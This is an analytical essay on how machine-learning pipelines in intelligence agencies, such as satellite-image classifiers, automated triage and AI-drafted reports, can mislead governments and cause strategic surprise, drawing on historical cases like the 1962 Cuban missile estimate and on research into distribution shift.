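# How AI in intelligence collection and analysis creates new sources of strategic surprise, and why they are hard to anticipate

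## Strategic surprise and the use of AI in intelligence work

A strategic surprise is an event that damages a state's major interests and that its leaders did not expect at all, or did not expect at that time, in that place or in that form. The usual examples are military attacks: Japan's on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Egypt and Syria's on Israel in October 1973, and Hamas's on Israel on 7 October 2023. Governments keep intelligence services largely to avoid such surprises. The services gather information about rivals, work out what it means and, if they judge that a harmful event may be coming, try to warn leaders in time to act.

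Over the past decade these services have handed parts of their work to machine learning, which is software that picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The public record is fullest for the United States, where such software now finds vehicles in satellite images, translates intercepted speech and drafts reports. Agencies adopted it partly in the hope of fewer surprises, since it lets them examine far more material than their staff could read or watch. But the software can also go wrong in ways that leave a government sure of something false about a rival, and so might cause the kind of surprise it was meant to prevent. Whether that possibility deserves its own category depends on what surprise means and on which stages of the work use the software.

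### Surprise, warning and failure

The standard definition of strategic surprise comes from Richard Betts, an American political scientist who also argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. Arnold, in *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy*, quotes him as saying that surprise occurs when "the victim does not appreciate whether, when, where, or how the adversary will strike." A government can be right about most of these and still be surprised by the rest. American officials knew that the Soviet Union was working on an atomic bomb, but they estimated that the first test would most likely come in mid-1953, and it came in August 1949. Arnold recounts that President Truman's defence secretary and one of his closest security advisers at first refused to believe it, and that the adviser hoped a reactor had blown up instead.

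Betts's definition covers attacks. Arnold argues for a wider one, because the consequences for the victim matter more than the intentions of whoever caused them. The Iranians who overthrew the Shah in 1979 did not set out to surprise Washington, but they destroyed an American strategy that relied on him as a barrier to Soviet influence. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, add that the surprised party must be a decision maker responsible for the policy in question, and that the event must call for a major response. They concede that this makes the label partly discretionary, because policymakers choose how to respond. People will therefore reasonably disagree about whether a given error, by a person or a machine, was strategically significant.

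Tactical surprise catches a unit or a commander off guard but leaves the state's wider position and assumptions largely unchanged. Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, thought that surprise was basically a matter of tactics, where distances and times are short; an army of his day moved too slowly to catch a whole country unawares. Arnold points out that mechanised armies and air power removed that limit, as Germany and Japan demonstrated in 1941. A misread image that leads a patrol to lose its vehicles causes tactical surprise, but the same misreading repeated along a whole border in the week before an invasion causes strategic surprise.

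A technological surprise is a rival's unexpected invention or unexpected use of an existing one. Langan Riekhof and Lin call such a surprise strategic only if it invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and requires a major response. Their examples include the Soviet atomic bomb of 1949, the satellite Sputnik in 1957 and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. They say estimates of the Soviet bomb's arrival were off by five years or more, though Arnold's dates give about four. Sputnik surprised Americans who had thought the Soviet Union too backward to launch a satellite first, and DeepSeek's model contradicted a belief in Washington that China could not produce competitive AI at scale. A rival's AI system that is better than anyone foresaw is also a technological surprise, but a state has a different problem when its own AI misleads it about a rival, which can happen even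 if the rival has invented nothing.

"Intelligence failure" is the loosest of these terms. Scholars have used it for a mismatch between intelligence estimates and what later information reveals. In *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure*, Gomez (2025) finds no agreed definition and notes that people apply the phrase to an agency's failure to predict, a policymaker's failure to act and lapses elsewhere in government. Two of his cases show the difference between failure and surprise. In 1962 American analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union would not put missiles in Cuba, but they advised continued surveillance in the same estimate, and American intelligence later found the missiles. In 1990 analysts correctly predicted that Yugoslavia would dissolve in ethnic violence, but their estimate had no apparent effect on policy, and policymakers seemed surprised when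 the violence began.

Betts wrote that "without response, warning is useless." Arnold's example is the Philippines, where US forces had nine hours' notice after Pearl Harbor, yet Japanese pilots still found American planes parked wingtip to wingtip. Machine learning in intelligence work is used almost entirely for warning rather than response. A model can introduce errors into the report that reaches a minister, but a minister who ignores a sound report makes a different kind of mistake, whether a person or a program wrote it.

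### Signals, noise and the unimagined

Warning can fail even when the evidence is there. Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor, the founding work on the subject, explained this by distinguishing signals from noise, a distinction that is still central to the field. A signal is a piece of evidence that points to an adversary's action or intention to act. Noise is the "background of irrelevant or inconsistent signals" that surrounds it. The American services held signals before December 1941, including intercepted diplomatic messages from Tokyo to Honolulu. A congressional review later faulted the intelligence offices of the War and Navy Departments for missing what those messages meant. But the services had only a handful of Japanese linguists to read such traffic, and much of what they read pointed somewhere else.

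Michael Handel, another scholar of surprise, traced noise to three sources, as Arnold summarises: the enemy, the international environment and the analysts themselves. Enemies deceive, but they also disagree among themselves, so contradictory signals can all be accurate. The environment can be so busy that people overlook one part of it, or so quiet that they expect the quiet to last. Analysts also judge what is relevant by their own assumptions. Before Pearl Harbor, even a better filter could have done only so much. Admiral Yamamoto began planning the attack in January 1941, but the Japanese General Staff resisted until October, so there was no decision to detect before then. Gomez quotes Wohlstetter's conclusion: "We have to accept the fact of uncertainty and learn to live with it."

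Much of the case for AI is that it could help with Wohlstetter's problem of separating signals from noise. Software that went through everything and passed on only what mattered would raise the proportion of signals analysts see, and fatigue or a shortage of linguists would not limit it. But somebody has to specify in advance what a signal looks like, either in words or by choosing examples.

A second distinction, which the Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir drew in a 1983 book, adds to that difficulty. A situational surprise comes from a known threat that analysts judged improbable, while a fundamental surprise comes from a scenario they never considered possible. In *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"*, Bar (2025), a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, treats the 1973 war as situational. Israeli intelligence had ample evidence that Egypt and Syria intended to attack, but discounted it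 because of a preconception that ruled the attack out. He reads Pearl Harbor in much the same way. The atomic bomb was a fundamental surprise for Japan's leaders, who knew of the science but thought the weapon infeasible. Bar suggests that the attacks of 11 September 2001 may also have been a fundamental surprise, because American intelligence requirements did not include hijacked airliners as weapons. Israel, he notes, had rehearsed almost exactly that scenario, so the category of a surprise depends on what its victim had imagined.

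A service can also recover faster from a situational surprise than from a fundamental one, because it already has the linguists, sources and files it needs. After a fundamental surprise, it must acquire them during the crisis. Bar calls 7 October "a situational surprise in the guise of a fundamental surprise", because Israel had deep knowledge of Hamas and used it soon after the attack.

Machine learning can contribute to either kind of surprise. A model trained to recognise a particular missile launcher may overlook one, which could lead to a situational surprise. It has no category for a weapon that nobody thought to include in its training examples. Bar describes a "streetlight effect" in ordinary intelligence work: a service asks for information about the threats it knows, receives it, and becomes more confident that those threats are the ones that matter. Training a model on past requirements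 could build this effect into software. Bar is more hopeful, and proposes using AI to flag trends well outside current requirements. Both outcomes are plausible, and which one an agency gets will depend on what it asks the software to look for.

### The AI pipeline, stage by stage

*AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on a foreign cabinet meeting or inspect a missile site, so they delegate collecting and interpreting information to an intelligence service. A service that uses AI then delegates some of this work to software. An AI pipeline is the chain of machine-learning steps that turns collected data into alerts, summaries or reports. It has five stages, though these overlap in real systems and people are still involved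 at many of the handoffs between them.

An agency must first choose what to collect, because it wants to photograph more places than its satellite time allows. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the United States, describes a planned service that would continuously present options to the agency's human collection managers, taking into account the limits of the satellites, standing needs and unfolding events. A poor choice is hard to repair, because no later check can recover an image that no satellite took.

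The next step is triage, the automated sorting that decides which collected items a human will see. This is usually done by a classifier, a program that assigns each item, such as a square of satellite image, to a category, such as "missile launcher" or "no missile launcher". NGA compares such systems to sophisticated calculators or pattern matchers, like those that unlock a phone when they recognise its owner's face. Instead of writing rules for what a launcher looks like, engineers collect training data, thousands or millions of examples that people have already labelled, and adjust the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The classifier can therefore recognise launchers only by the patterns it drew from those examples.

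A classifier normally outputs a score, say between 0 and 1, and the agency has to set a threshold, the minimum score at which an item goes to an analyst. To illustrate the threshold's effect with invented numbers, suppose a day's images are divided into 100,000 squares, of which 20 contain a launcher.

| Threshold | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | Empty squares flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 2 | about 1,000 |
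| 0.9 | 12 | 8 | about 100 |

An empty square that triggers an alert is a false positive, or false alarm, and a launcher that falls below the threshold is a false negative, or miss. If the office has enough people to check only 150 alerts a day, it has to use the higher threshold and misses eight launchers. Even then, only about one alert in nine is real, because launchers are so rare. This matters for surprise because analysts see the false positives every working day and complain about them, but nobody checks the squares that contain the false negatives.

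Fusion, the third stage, combines the information kept by the first two. The system might link a launcher in an image, an intercepted phone call and a local notice of a road closure into one picture of a unit on the move. NGA feeds detections from its imagery software into several other military platforms. Another of its programmes, ASPEN, aims to build a "pattern of life", a baseline of how an adversary normally behaves, so that departures from it can give advance warning. But if the system has wrongly learned to treat a slow build-up as normal, the final phase of that build-up may not stand out.

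Large language models help with drafting, the step that turns the picture into prose. Engineers train such a model on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, then train it further to follow instructions. When asked to summarize a set of documents, the model writes the summary by making that prediction repeatedly. The result reads fluently whether or not it is true. The false statements are called hallucinations. Speaking of the models of 2024, Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, told reporters that one should treat a model prone to hallucinations as a "crazy, drunk friend", according to Fortune (2024).

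How much of an analyst's job this covers is disputed. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026) treats sensemaking as the core of the work: forming hypotheses, judging between competing interpretations, assessing confidence, and bringing out dissent. She holds that AI cannot think, and notes that a language model, if asked, will generate text saying that it can generate patterns but not new knowledge. A model's description of itself is weak evidence of whether it can think. Her list is still useful, because a well-written draft can give the impression that all of these steps were taken when neither an analyst nor a model has weighed a second hypothesis.

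The last stage is dissemination, the delivery of intelligence to commanders, ministers or a president. Software can send an alert or a finished report directly to these readers. When it does, no analyst checks for errors from earlier stages before a reader acts on it.

### What agencies had in use in 2025 and 2026

NGA has described its imagery work in the most detail. Its main system, Maven, began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to apply machine learning to drone video and satellite photographs that the military had too few people to look at. NGA took over the imagery side in January 2023. The software detects, identifies and characterises objects in images and video, and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. By May 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users across the armed services and combatant commands, according to the agency's then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, in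 Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). NGA also buys detections from the satellite company Maxar. *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025) describes a contract under which Maxar identifies aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars at sites around the world and delivers the results within hours of taking the image.

NGA says the accuracy of Maven's models has improved "to meet or exceed human" performance in detection, classification and tracking. It gives no error rates or test conditions, so outsiders cannot tell for which objects, or in what weather, the claim holds. The pressure to automate is easier to document. Whitworth's successor, Lieutenant General Bredenkamp, told Congress that the volume of data NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize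 GEOINT* (2026) reports that in May 2026 she announced a forthcoming "blueprint for becoming an AI first organization".

By then, NGA was making some products without any human involvement. In June 2025 Whitworth said that the agency was circulating reports labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), and that these reached the most senior levels of government. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the label includes a matrix, which software fills in automatically, showing which steps a machine performed, for instance whether software interpreted the image or only sent the product out. This is a simple form of provenance, the record of where information came from and what was done to it. Whitworth wanted readers to know what they were looking at so that they could ask further questions. He also said that a human may need to double-check the model in matters such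 as targeting and warning.

Much less is public about the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security commentary site, describes an NSA language programme that automates speaker identification and translation in more than 90 languages, so that analysts can sort millions of intercepted communications and focus on the relevant ones. The article gives no error rates. If the description is right, analysts hear about only the conversations that the software selects, and few analysts could check its output across so many languages.

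The CIA's best-known tool is OSIRIS, which works on open-source intelligence, meaning unclassified material that anyone can obtain or buy. Fortune reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using it by May 2024. It writes annotated summaries, answers follow-up questions through a chatbot and runs on several commercial models. Ewbank (2024), in a paper for the Aspen Institute, reports that "AI-powered workflows" for triage, translation and transcription produce the material that the language model summarises. An analyst who reads an OSIRIS summary of foreign broadcasts may therefore be relying on four models in turn, which selected, transcribed, translated and summarised the material.

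The AI-generated report that attracted most attention came from the CIA. On 9 April 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that in the previous year it had run more than 300 AI projects and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports his remarks but does not claim that the report was produced without people. Other accounts use stronger wording. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report "written without human involvement", and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, describes a "fully autonomous" one. Neither Defense One nor Semafor states the report's subject, who read it or whether it proved accurate. It was at most a first for the CIA, since NGA had been circulating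 AI-generated intelligence since at least June 2025, and Semafor hedges on whether it was the first anywhere.

Ellis said that in the near future, AI "coworkers" on the CIA's analytic platforms would help draft key judgements, edit them and compare them with the agency's standards, but would not "do the thinking for our analysts". Within a decade, though, he expected officers to manage teams of AI agents. The Cipher Brief, summarising him, lists questions that analysts were still working through in 2026, including how to source and validate AI-assisted analysis and how much confidence to attach to it. The CIA is adopting AI before these questions are settled. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech."

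### When AI creates a surprise

States suffered strategic surprises long before they used AI, so an agency's use of a model does not establish that AI caused a later surprise. A surprise counts as created by AI only if it would not have happened without the machine-learning step and that step misled the state on a matter of strategic importance. If either condition is not met, AI may have been useless, but it only failed to prevent a surprise that had other causes.

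The first part is a counterfactual, and the result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. It should be compared with what the agency would actually have done with its staff and data, not with a perfect analyst who has unlimited time. If people used to check the images by hand, the comparison is with those people. If nobody would have looked, a miss by the model leaves the state no more ignorant than before, unless someone concluded from the lack of an alert that all was well.

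The second part requires that the output led leaders to believe something false, whether that a threat existed or that it didn't. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had continued its weapons of mass destruction programmes, but after the invasion American forces found no evidence of them. Langan Riekhof and Lin count this among strategic surprises. People made that mistake, but a pipeline could make a similar one by reporting preparations for an attack when there are none. A sound machine-written report that leaders ignore, as they ignored the Yugoslavia estimate, does not meet this requirement.

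The evidence varies in strength. A laboratory result shows that a model can fail under conditions a researcher chose. A field test shows failure with working equipment in realistic surroundings. In a near miss, an error enters real operations but someone catches it. Only an actual surprise meets the test, because it shows that an error passed through the whole process uncaught.

Two invented cases illustrate the test. In the first, a country watches twelve rail yards across its border. Analysts used to look at every image, but the agency installs a classifier trained to spot tanks using pictures of them on open flatcars, and moves the analysts to other duties. The neighbour then ships its armour under ordinary freight covers. Every score falls below the threshold, and the daily summary reads "no armour detected at any yard". The cabinet relies on that summary when it decides against calling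 up reserves. The neighbour invades nine days later. When one of the old analysts goes back to the images, she picks out the covered shapes within minutes. AI created this surprise, because analysts following the old procedure would have caught the movement, and the cabinet acted on a false belief that came from the software's output.

In the second case, the same country has the same classifier, but the neighbour moves nothing by rail. Five people decide on the attack in a closed room and use troops that have stood near the border for years. The classifier correctly finds no armour in the rail yards, and the language model correctly summarises a bland week in the neighbour's press. The cabinet would have been just as surprised without the software, so AI failed to prevent the surprise but did not cause it. Similarly, no filter could have found the Pearl Harbor decision before the Japanese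 leadership had made it.

The first case is harder to judge if the agency never had enough people to watch those yards, so that without the classifier nobody would have opened the images. The miss itself then does no harm. But a cabinet that knows it has no coverage of twelve rail yards may call up some reserves as a precaution, while one that reads "no armour detected" may not. If the summary changed the decision, the surprise still passes the test, and the harm came from replacing an acknowledged gap with false reassurance. An inquiry could settle this only with a record of what the ministers read, which step of the pipeline produced it and how much they relied on it. NGA's label provides part of the information about which step produced it.

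## Brittle models and what automated triage misses

The rail-yard classifier failed because its training pictures showed tanks on open flatcars, while the neighbour shipped its tanks under freight covers. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. An enemy can design inputs to fool a model, but distribution shift can happen without any such intent, and the neighbour need not have known that the classifier existed. Shift can also occur when armies buy new equipment, repaint the old or change how they load trains, when satellite operators launch new cameras, or when snow falls.

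The damage occurs because training minimizes the model's average error over its examples. This makes errors rare in the kinds of cases that have many examples, but barely constrains the model's output in others. In use, the model may meet different images, as when snow covers a vehicle park, or a different mix of labels, as when a rare launcher becomes common in the month before a war. The correct label for the same kind of image may also change, which a sharper camera won't fix. For example, a column of fuel trucks that has meant an annual exercise for ten years may mean an invasion the next year.

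A shift doesn't reliably lower the model's confidence score either. A typical classifier's scores must add up to 1 across its categories, so even an object that belongs to none of them often gets one score well above the rest. Brittleness is a sharp loss of accuracy after a change in the input that a human would handle easily. Not every shift causes such a loss, and some models lose only a few points of accuracy in a new setting.

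### How much accuracy models lose

NGA does not publish the conditions under which it tests Maven, so the best figures come from civilian models. In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested Prithvi-EO-2.0, a model from NASA and IBM that identifies crops from satellite images. Engineers trained it on a global archive of satellite images and then on about 5,000 labelled American samples. It takes three images of the same ground from different dates and sorts each patch into one of 13 classes, such as corn, forest or open water.

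Kolluru and colleagues ran the model unchanged at 37 sites in 12 countries and compared its output with existing regional crop maps. On average, its labels matched the maps for 65% of the ground at the US sites, 55% in South America, 46% in Canada and 40% in Europe. Part of the decline may come from differences between the maps, since each region has its own.

A second experiment removed that doubt. The researchers ran the model at eight sites on images from inside and outside the growing season, keeping the place, year and reference map the same. Accuracy was lower outside the growing season at all eight. At Urbana, Illinois, in the country that supplied the training samples, it fell from 76% to 10%, while the model's average confidence, the score it gave to its chosen label, fell only from 0.78 to 0.57. At Kearney, Nebraska, accuracy fell from 84% to 36% and confidence from 0.85 to 0.76,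 which was still higher than the model's growing-season confidence at six of the eight sites.

These are laboratory results, though the images were real and the researchers used the model as an ordinary user would. We can't infer from them how a military classifier would do in winter. Crops differ from one another mainly in how they change over a season, whereas a tank has roughly the same shape in any month, and the model did much better out of season on water and buildings than on crops. The model also received no dates with its images, and a person would have asked when they were taken. The gap between accuracy and confidence probably does carry over to military classifiers, because it depends on how classifiers produce scores and not on anything specific to corn.

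Prithvi learned from images spaced widely over a season, but a warning officer wants recent ones. When Kolluru and colleagues cut the gap between images to 15 days, accuracy averaged 49%, compared with 60% at 75 days. They also corrupted one colour band at a time, as a faulty or unfamiliar sensor might. The model performed better when the band was replaced by its average value than when it was set to a value outside the normal range.

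Much of this trouble comes from training overhead-imagery systems in one region and deploying them in another, a practice that *ShadowTransfer* (2026) describes as routine. The paper adds that no previous benchmark could measure the resulting loss in performance for shadow detection.

For language models, unfamiliar conditions usually mean unfamiliar wording or an unfamiliar kind of problem. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, reports that these models are somewhat resilient to mild changes because they train on so much text, but that their performance can degrade abruptly on another language or highly specialised jargon. Intercepted conversations may well contain both.

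Even rewording a question can make a model less accurate. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), six models answered 61.5% of questions correctly in their original form and 54.5% when the questions referred to the same things indirectly. GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall, but Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6 points. Qwen had been the most accurate on the original wording, so a high test score did not guarantee that a model could handle rewording. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), the best of 11 models solved familiar puzzles almost perfectly but did much worse on slightly altered versions.

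*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports a steeper drop in performance. Two fairly small models learned to solve two-step reasoning problems perfectly, but then failed almost every problem that took three steps or only one. The one-step failures make this a clear case of brittleness, because a person who could solve two-step problems would find one-step problems easier.

Some evidence suggests that newer designs help. In *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025), GPT-4.1 did much worse when the data followed an unusual pattern, but o4-mini, a model built to reason at length before answering, declined less. All the models in these tests are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may decline even less. The tests used puzzles and exam questions, so their percentages don't measure error rates for intelligence reports.

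### A million items a day

Even without any distribution shift, triage has trouble with rare events.

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 items a day, of which 10 matter. Its sensitivity, the share of important items that it flags, is 99%. Its specificity, the share of unimportant items that it correctly discards, is also 99%. On an average day it flags 9.9 of the 10 important items. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990, which makes about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that a given alert is real follows from Bayes' rule, where the base rate is the share of all items that matter:

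P(real | alert) = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

With a base rate of 10 in a million, roughly one alert in 1,000 is a real item. If each alert takes two minutes to check, the office needs 334 hours a day to check them all, or about 42 analysts on eight-hour shifts.

Few offices have 42 people to spare for this, so the manager raises the threshold until the staff can cope. Suppose this cuts false alarms to 500 a day and sensitivity to 60%.

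| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99% | 60% |
| Specificity | 99% | 99.95% |
| False alarms a day | about 10,000 | about 500 |
| Important items flagged | 9.9 | 6 |
| Important items discarded | 0.1 | 4 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1 in 1,011 | 1 in 84 |
| Hours of checking | 334 | 17 |

The office misses four important items a day, or about 1,460 a year, without any record of the misses. The change will still look like a success, because the office can show from its own records that an alert is now twelve times as likely to be real and that the backlog is gone.

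The manager could ask someone to check a random sample of 1,000 discarded items. Only four of the roughly 999,500 discarded items matter, so the check has about a 0.4% chance of finding one. If the office repeats the check every day, it will take 250 days on average to find the first one, and by then the system will have discarded about 1,000 important items. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one on a given day, staff would have to read about 527,000 discarded items, which would leave little reason to have a filter.

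Without the classifier, staff who read 506 randomly chosen items a day would find an important one about every 200 days, while the classifier at its higher threshold finds six a day. Real analysts don't choose at random, and they may do far better where they know the target. But an agency that cannot read a million items would be foolish to reject triage because it misses four in ten of the important ones.

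Distribution shift makes misses more frequent and harder to notice. Suppose the rival fields a new launcher and the model's sensitivity drops from 60% to 10%. Total alerts fall from about 506 a day to 501, but nobody will notice because the total varies by about 22 in either direction by chance. Staff would notice confirmed finds dropping from six a day to one, but the same drop would occur if the rival had become less active. Only someone who looks at the discarded images can tell which has happened.

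The misses also cluster, so a sensitivity of 60% may mean that the classifier catches every old launcher and none of the new ones. If the system misses a vehicle on Monday, an analyst can reasonably expect it to catch the next one on Tuesday only if the misses are independent. In the rail-yard case, every tank travelled under the same sort of cover, and every score fell below the threshold.

The strategic harm comes when leaders treat the absence of an alert as evidence. Imagine a minister who thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is moving a launcher through a certain valley. The system reports nothing. If its sensitivity really is 99%, she should lower her estimate to about 0.25%. If a new paint scheme has cut its sensitivity to 10%, she should lower it only to about 18%. The screen looks the same in both cases, and she has no way of knowing which number to use. A test done on last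 year's launchers would give her the first. (Testing for rare failures has statistical limits of its own, even when the test data are up to date.)

### The Cuban estimate of 1962

Human analysts also learn from past cases, and they can be just as wrong when a rival departs from past behaviour. In the summer of 1962 Soviet ships began carrying arms to Cuba on an unprecedented scale. The first ballistic missiles had probably arrived by 19 September, when American intelligence issued an estimate, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). It granted that such missiles would bring Moscow a considerable military advantage, but held that putting them on the island would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date".

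Sherman Kent chaired the board responsible for the estimate. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) explains that his colleagues had no direct evidence of missiles, so they reasoned from precedent. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and his colleagues assumed they must have known how strongly Americans felt about Cuba. Kent writes that the pattern of Soviet foreign policy strongly suggested they would not put missiles there.

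The agencies' own filters also relied on precedent. Lehman (1962), in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, an internal review written weeks after the crisis, counts 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba before 1962. All were false or mistaken, so analysts had come to distrust such reports. In August 1962 the CIA ordered its current-intelligence staff not to publish anything on missile bases until photo interpreters had checked it. The rule was sensible given that record, but interpreters could check a report only if someone had photographed the location.

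From 10 September, aircraft photographed much less of Cuba. The Kennedy administration had learned that the island now had the type of anti-aircraft missile that shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union in 1960, and it feared another incident. Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, shows that the administration replaced long flights across the island with trips along the coast and short dashes over parts of the centre and east. Bad weather delayed flights further. Missile equipment reached the San Cristóbal area in the west on 17 or 18 September, but no U-2 photographed it until 14 October, after a 45-day gap in coverage.

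The mistaken estimate came from relying on precedent, not from the gap. Even perfect photographs could have shown missile equipment near San Cristóbal no earlier than two days before the estimate came out. But for almost a month, the gap delayed the photographs that would have corrected the error. Whether the error also prolonged the gap is disputed. Lehman found no sign that anyone used the estimate to argue against flights, while Holland thinks it reinforced the conventional wisdom and made the restrictions harder to reverse. Lehman was reviewing his own agency, so his finding should be treated with some caution, but he was also much closer to the events.

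People made all the mistakes in this episode, which counts as a near miss for warning because the Americans found the missiles before they judged any ready to fire.

Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, argues in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) that a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same error. (He also writes that the United States flew no U-2s over Cuba for 38 days, but Holland's account shows that flights continued on restricted routes.) The CIA's files suggest that he is right about the model. After 211 false reports and no true ones, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a run of failures, gives the next report a 1 in 213 chance of being true. A classifier trained on those files would have learned to discard missile reports from Cuba and would have scored perfectly on any test drawn from them.

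Software that looked for departures from the pattern might have done better. Lehman faults the estimate for treating the build-up like earlier, slower Soviet aid programmes even though there was already good evidence that it was different. He also points to Indonesia, where Soviet crews in August 1962 operated some of the weapons Moscow had supplied for a confrontation with the Dutch. A program that compared Cuban shipping with previous years would surely have flagged the change, but analysts had already flagged it and disagreed about what it meant. As late as 29 August, the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the traffic probably reflected planned increases in trade.

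The CIA's director, John McCone, did suspect missiles, because he could not see why Moscow would pay for such extensive air defences unless it had something to hide. He was partly wrong, since the Soviet plan used the defences to protect the missiles from attack, not to prevent American reconnaissance. But he reached his conclusion by thinking about motives, and records of how often things happened in the past offer little help with that. The estimators had considered the same hypothesis, as a modern language model certainly could have, but they gave it too low a probability. An estimate of January 1962 had also called Soviet bases in the Caribbean possible but "unlikely for some time to come", according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. A model that took its probabilities from the same history would probably have made the same mistake. Past data are a better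 guide to frequent events, such as the insurgent attacks in Afghanistan that an AI system helped to predict, according to *Raven Sentry* (Spahr, 2024).

Kent would not have accepted that any method could have done much better. He thought no process could predict an opponent's dramatic mistakes, and he warned that analysts who always report the worst case will lose their audience. He joked that the only alternatives to his method were the "programmer" with his computer and the medicine man. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, replies that experts can be poorly placed to recognise a radical change in their own field, which he calls the "paradox of expertise". He wants analysts to state their assumptions and tell policymakers about unlikely but important outcomes. In effect, they disagree about where to set the threshold for a warning, and better software would not settle that disagreement,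 because Kent worried more about false alarms and Smith about misses.

### When alerts steer collection

So far the classifier has only sorted data it had no part in collecting. If its alerts also influence which areas satellites image next, its errors can change the data it receives.

Imagine a satellite that takes 100 useful images a day of two border regions, north and south. Military activity is equal in both, and one image in ten shows something important. A classifier catches 60% of these important images in the north but 30% in the south, where the rival has newer equipment. Planners start by assigning 50 images a day to each region, then divide the images each week in proportion to the previous week's confirmed alerts.

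In the first week the north produces three confirmed alerts a day and the south 1.5, so in the second week the planners give the north 67 images a day and the south 33. The ratio then doubles each week, to 80 and 20, then 89 and 11, then 94 and 6. By the sixth week the south gets three images a day and produces one confirmed alert about every eleven days. An official who reads these figures would conclude that the south is quiet.

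The planners reasonably followed the evidence, but the evidence shrank fastest where the classifier was weakest. Retraining can make this worse. If engineers use the alerts that analysts confirm as new training examples, nearly all of them will come from the north, and the classifier will improve where it was already good. Even a classifier that is equally accurate in both regions won't correct a poor initial split. If the planners begin with 60 images for the north and 40 for the south, the alerts will arrive in the same proportion and appear to justify the split.

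This is arithmetic, not a measurement of any agency's system. In practice, collection managers' standing requirements and their own judgement would slow the drift. NGA's planned collection service would also weigh standing needs, so it might not behave this way. The drift depends largely on how heavily such a system weights recent alerts.

A similar loop formed without any software in the surveillance of Cuba. Flights on 29 August and 5 September found anti-aircraft missiles, so planners routed later flights away from them. Lehman notes that the anti-aircraft sites surrounded the areas where the Soviet Union planned to put its ballistic missiles. The rerouting therefore removed coverage from the places that most needed it. Meanwhile, as Holland recounts, officials rebutted critics by citing the photographs they did have, and newspaper columnists described the surveillance as "elaborate" or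 "total".

### Defences and their costs

Retraining on new examples can correct for distribution shift, but an intelligence service may not have enough of them. Kolluru and colleagues cite earlier work that found that restoring a crop model's accuracy in a new region typically takes about 3,000 labelled samples per class. A service that has just learned of a new launcher may have only a dozen pictures of it. Engineers can generate synthetic examples, but Brenner points out that these mimic historical data, so they are a poor source of things nobody has seen.

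An agency can also use novelty detection to try to flag unfamiliar inputs, even if it can't tell what they are. One method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same image through the model many times while randomly switching off parts of the network. If the answers vary a lot, the model probably has little basis for any of them. Kolluru and colleagues ran 20 such passes on each image. The resulting measure of uncertainty rose out of season at all eight sites, while ordinary confidence failed to flag the problem at seven of them.

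That result is encouraging, but an agency would find it hard to use as it stands. The researchers could compare each site's uncertainty with its level in the right season, but an agency would have no such baseline for a new site, which is where it would most want a warning. Without that comparison, an operator would need one alarm level for all sites, and judging by the researchers' figures, probably none would work well. Uncertainty at Kearney in the wrong season was 0.763, and an alarm set low enough to catch it would also have gone off at six of the eight sites in the right season.

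Speed is another limitation. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) tests three open-source detection tools on shifts between sets of remote-sensing images, with drones in mind. It finds trade-offs between how well a tool detects a shift and how fast it runs, which matters on an aircraft with little computing power. Novelty detectors also have a base-rate problem, because most unfamiliar things are harmless, such as a new model of tractor or the first snow of the year. A detector that flags 1% of a million daily items as unfamiliar adds 10,000 alerts a day.

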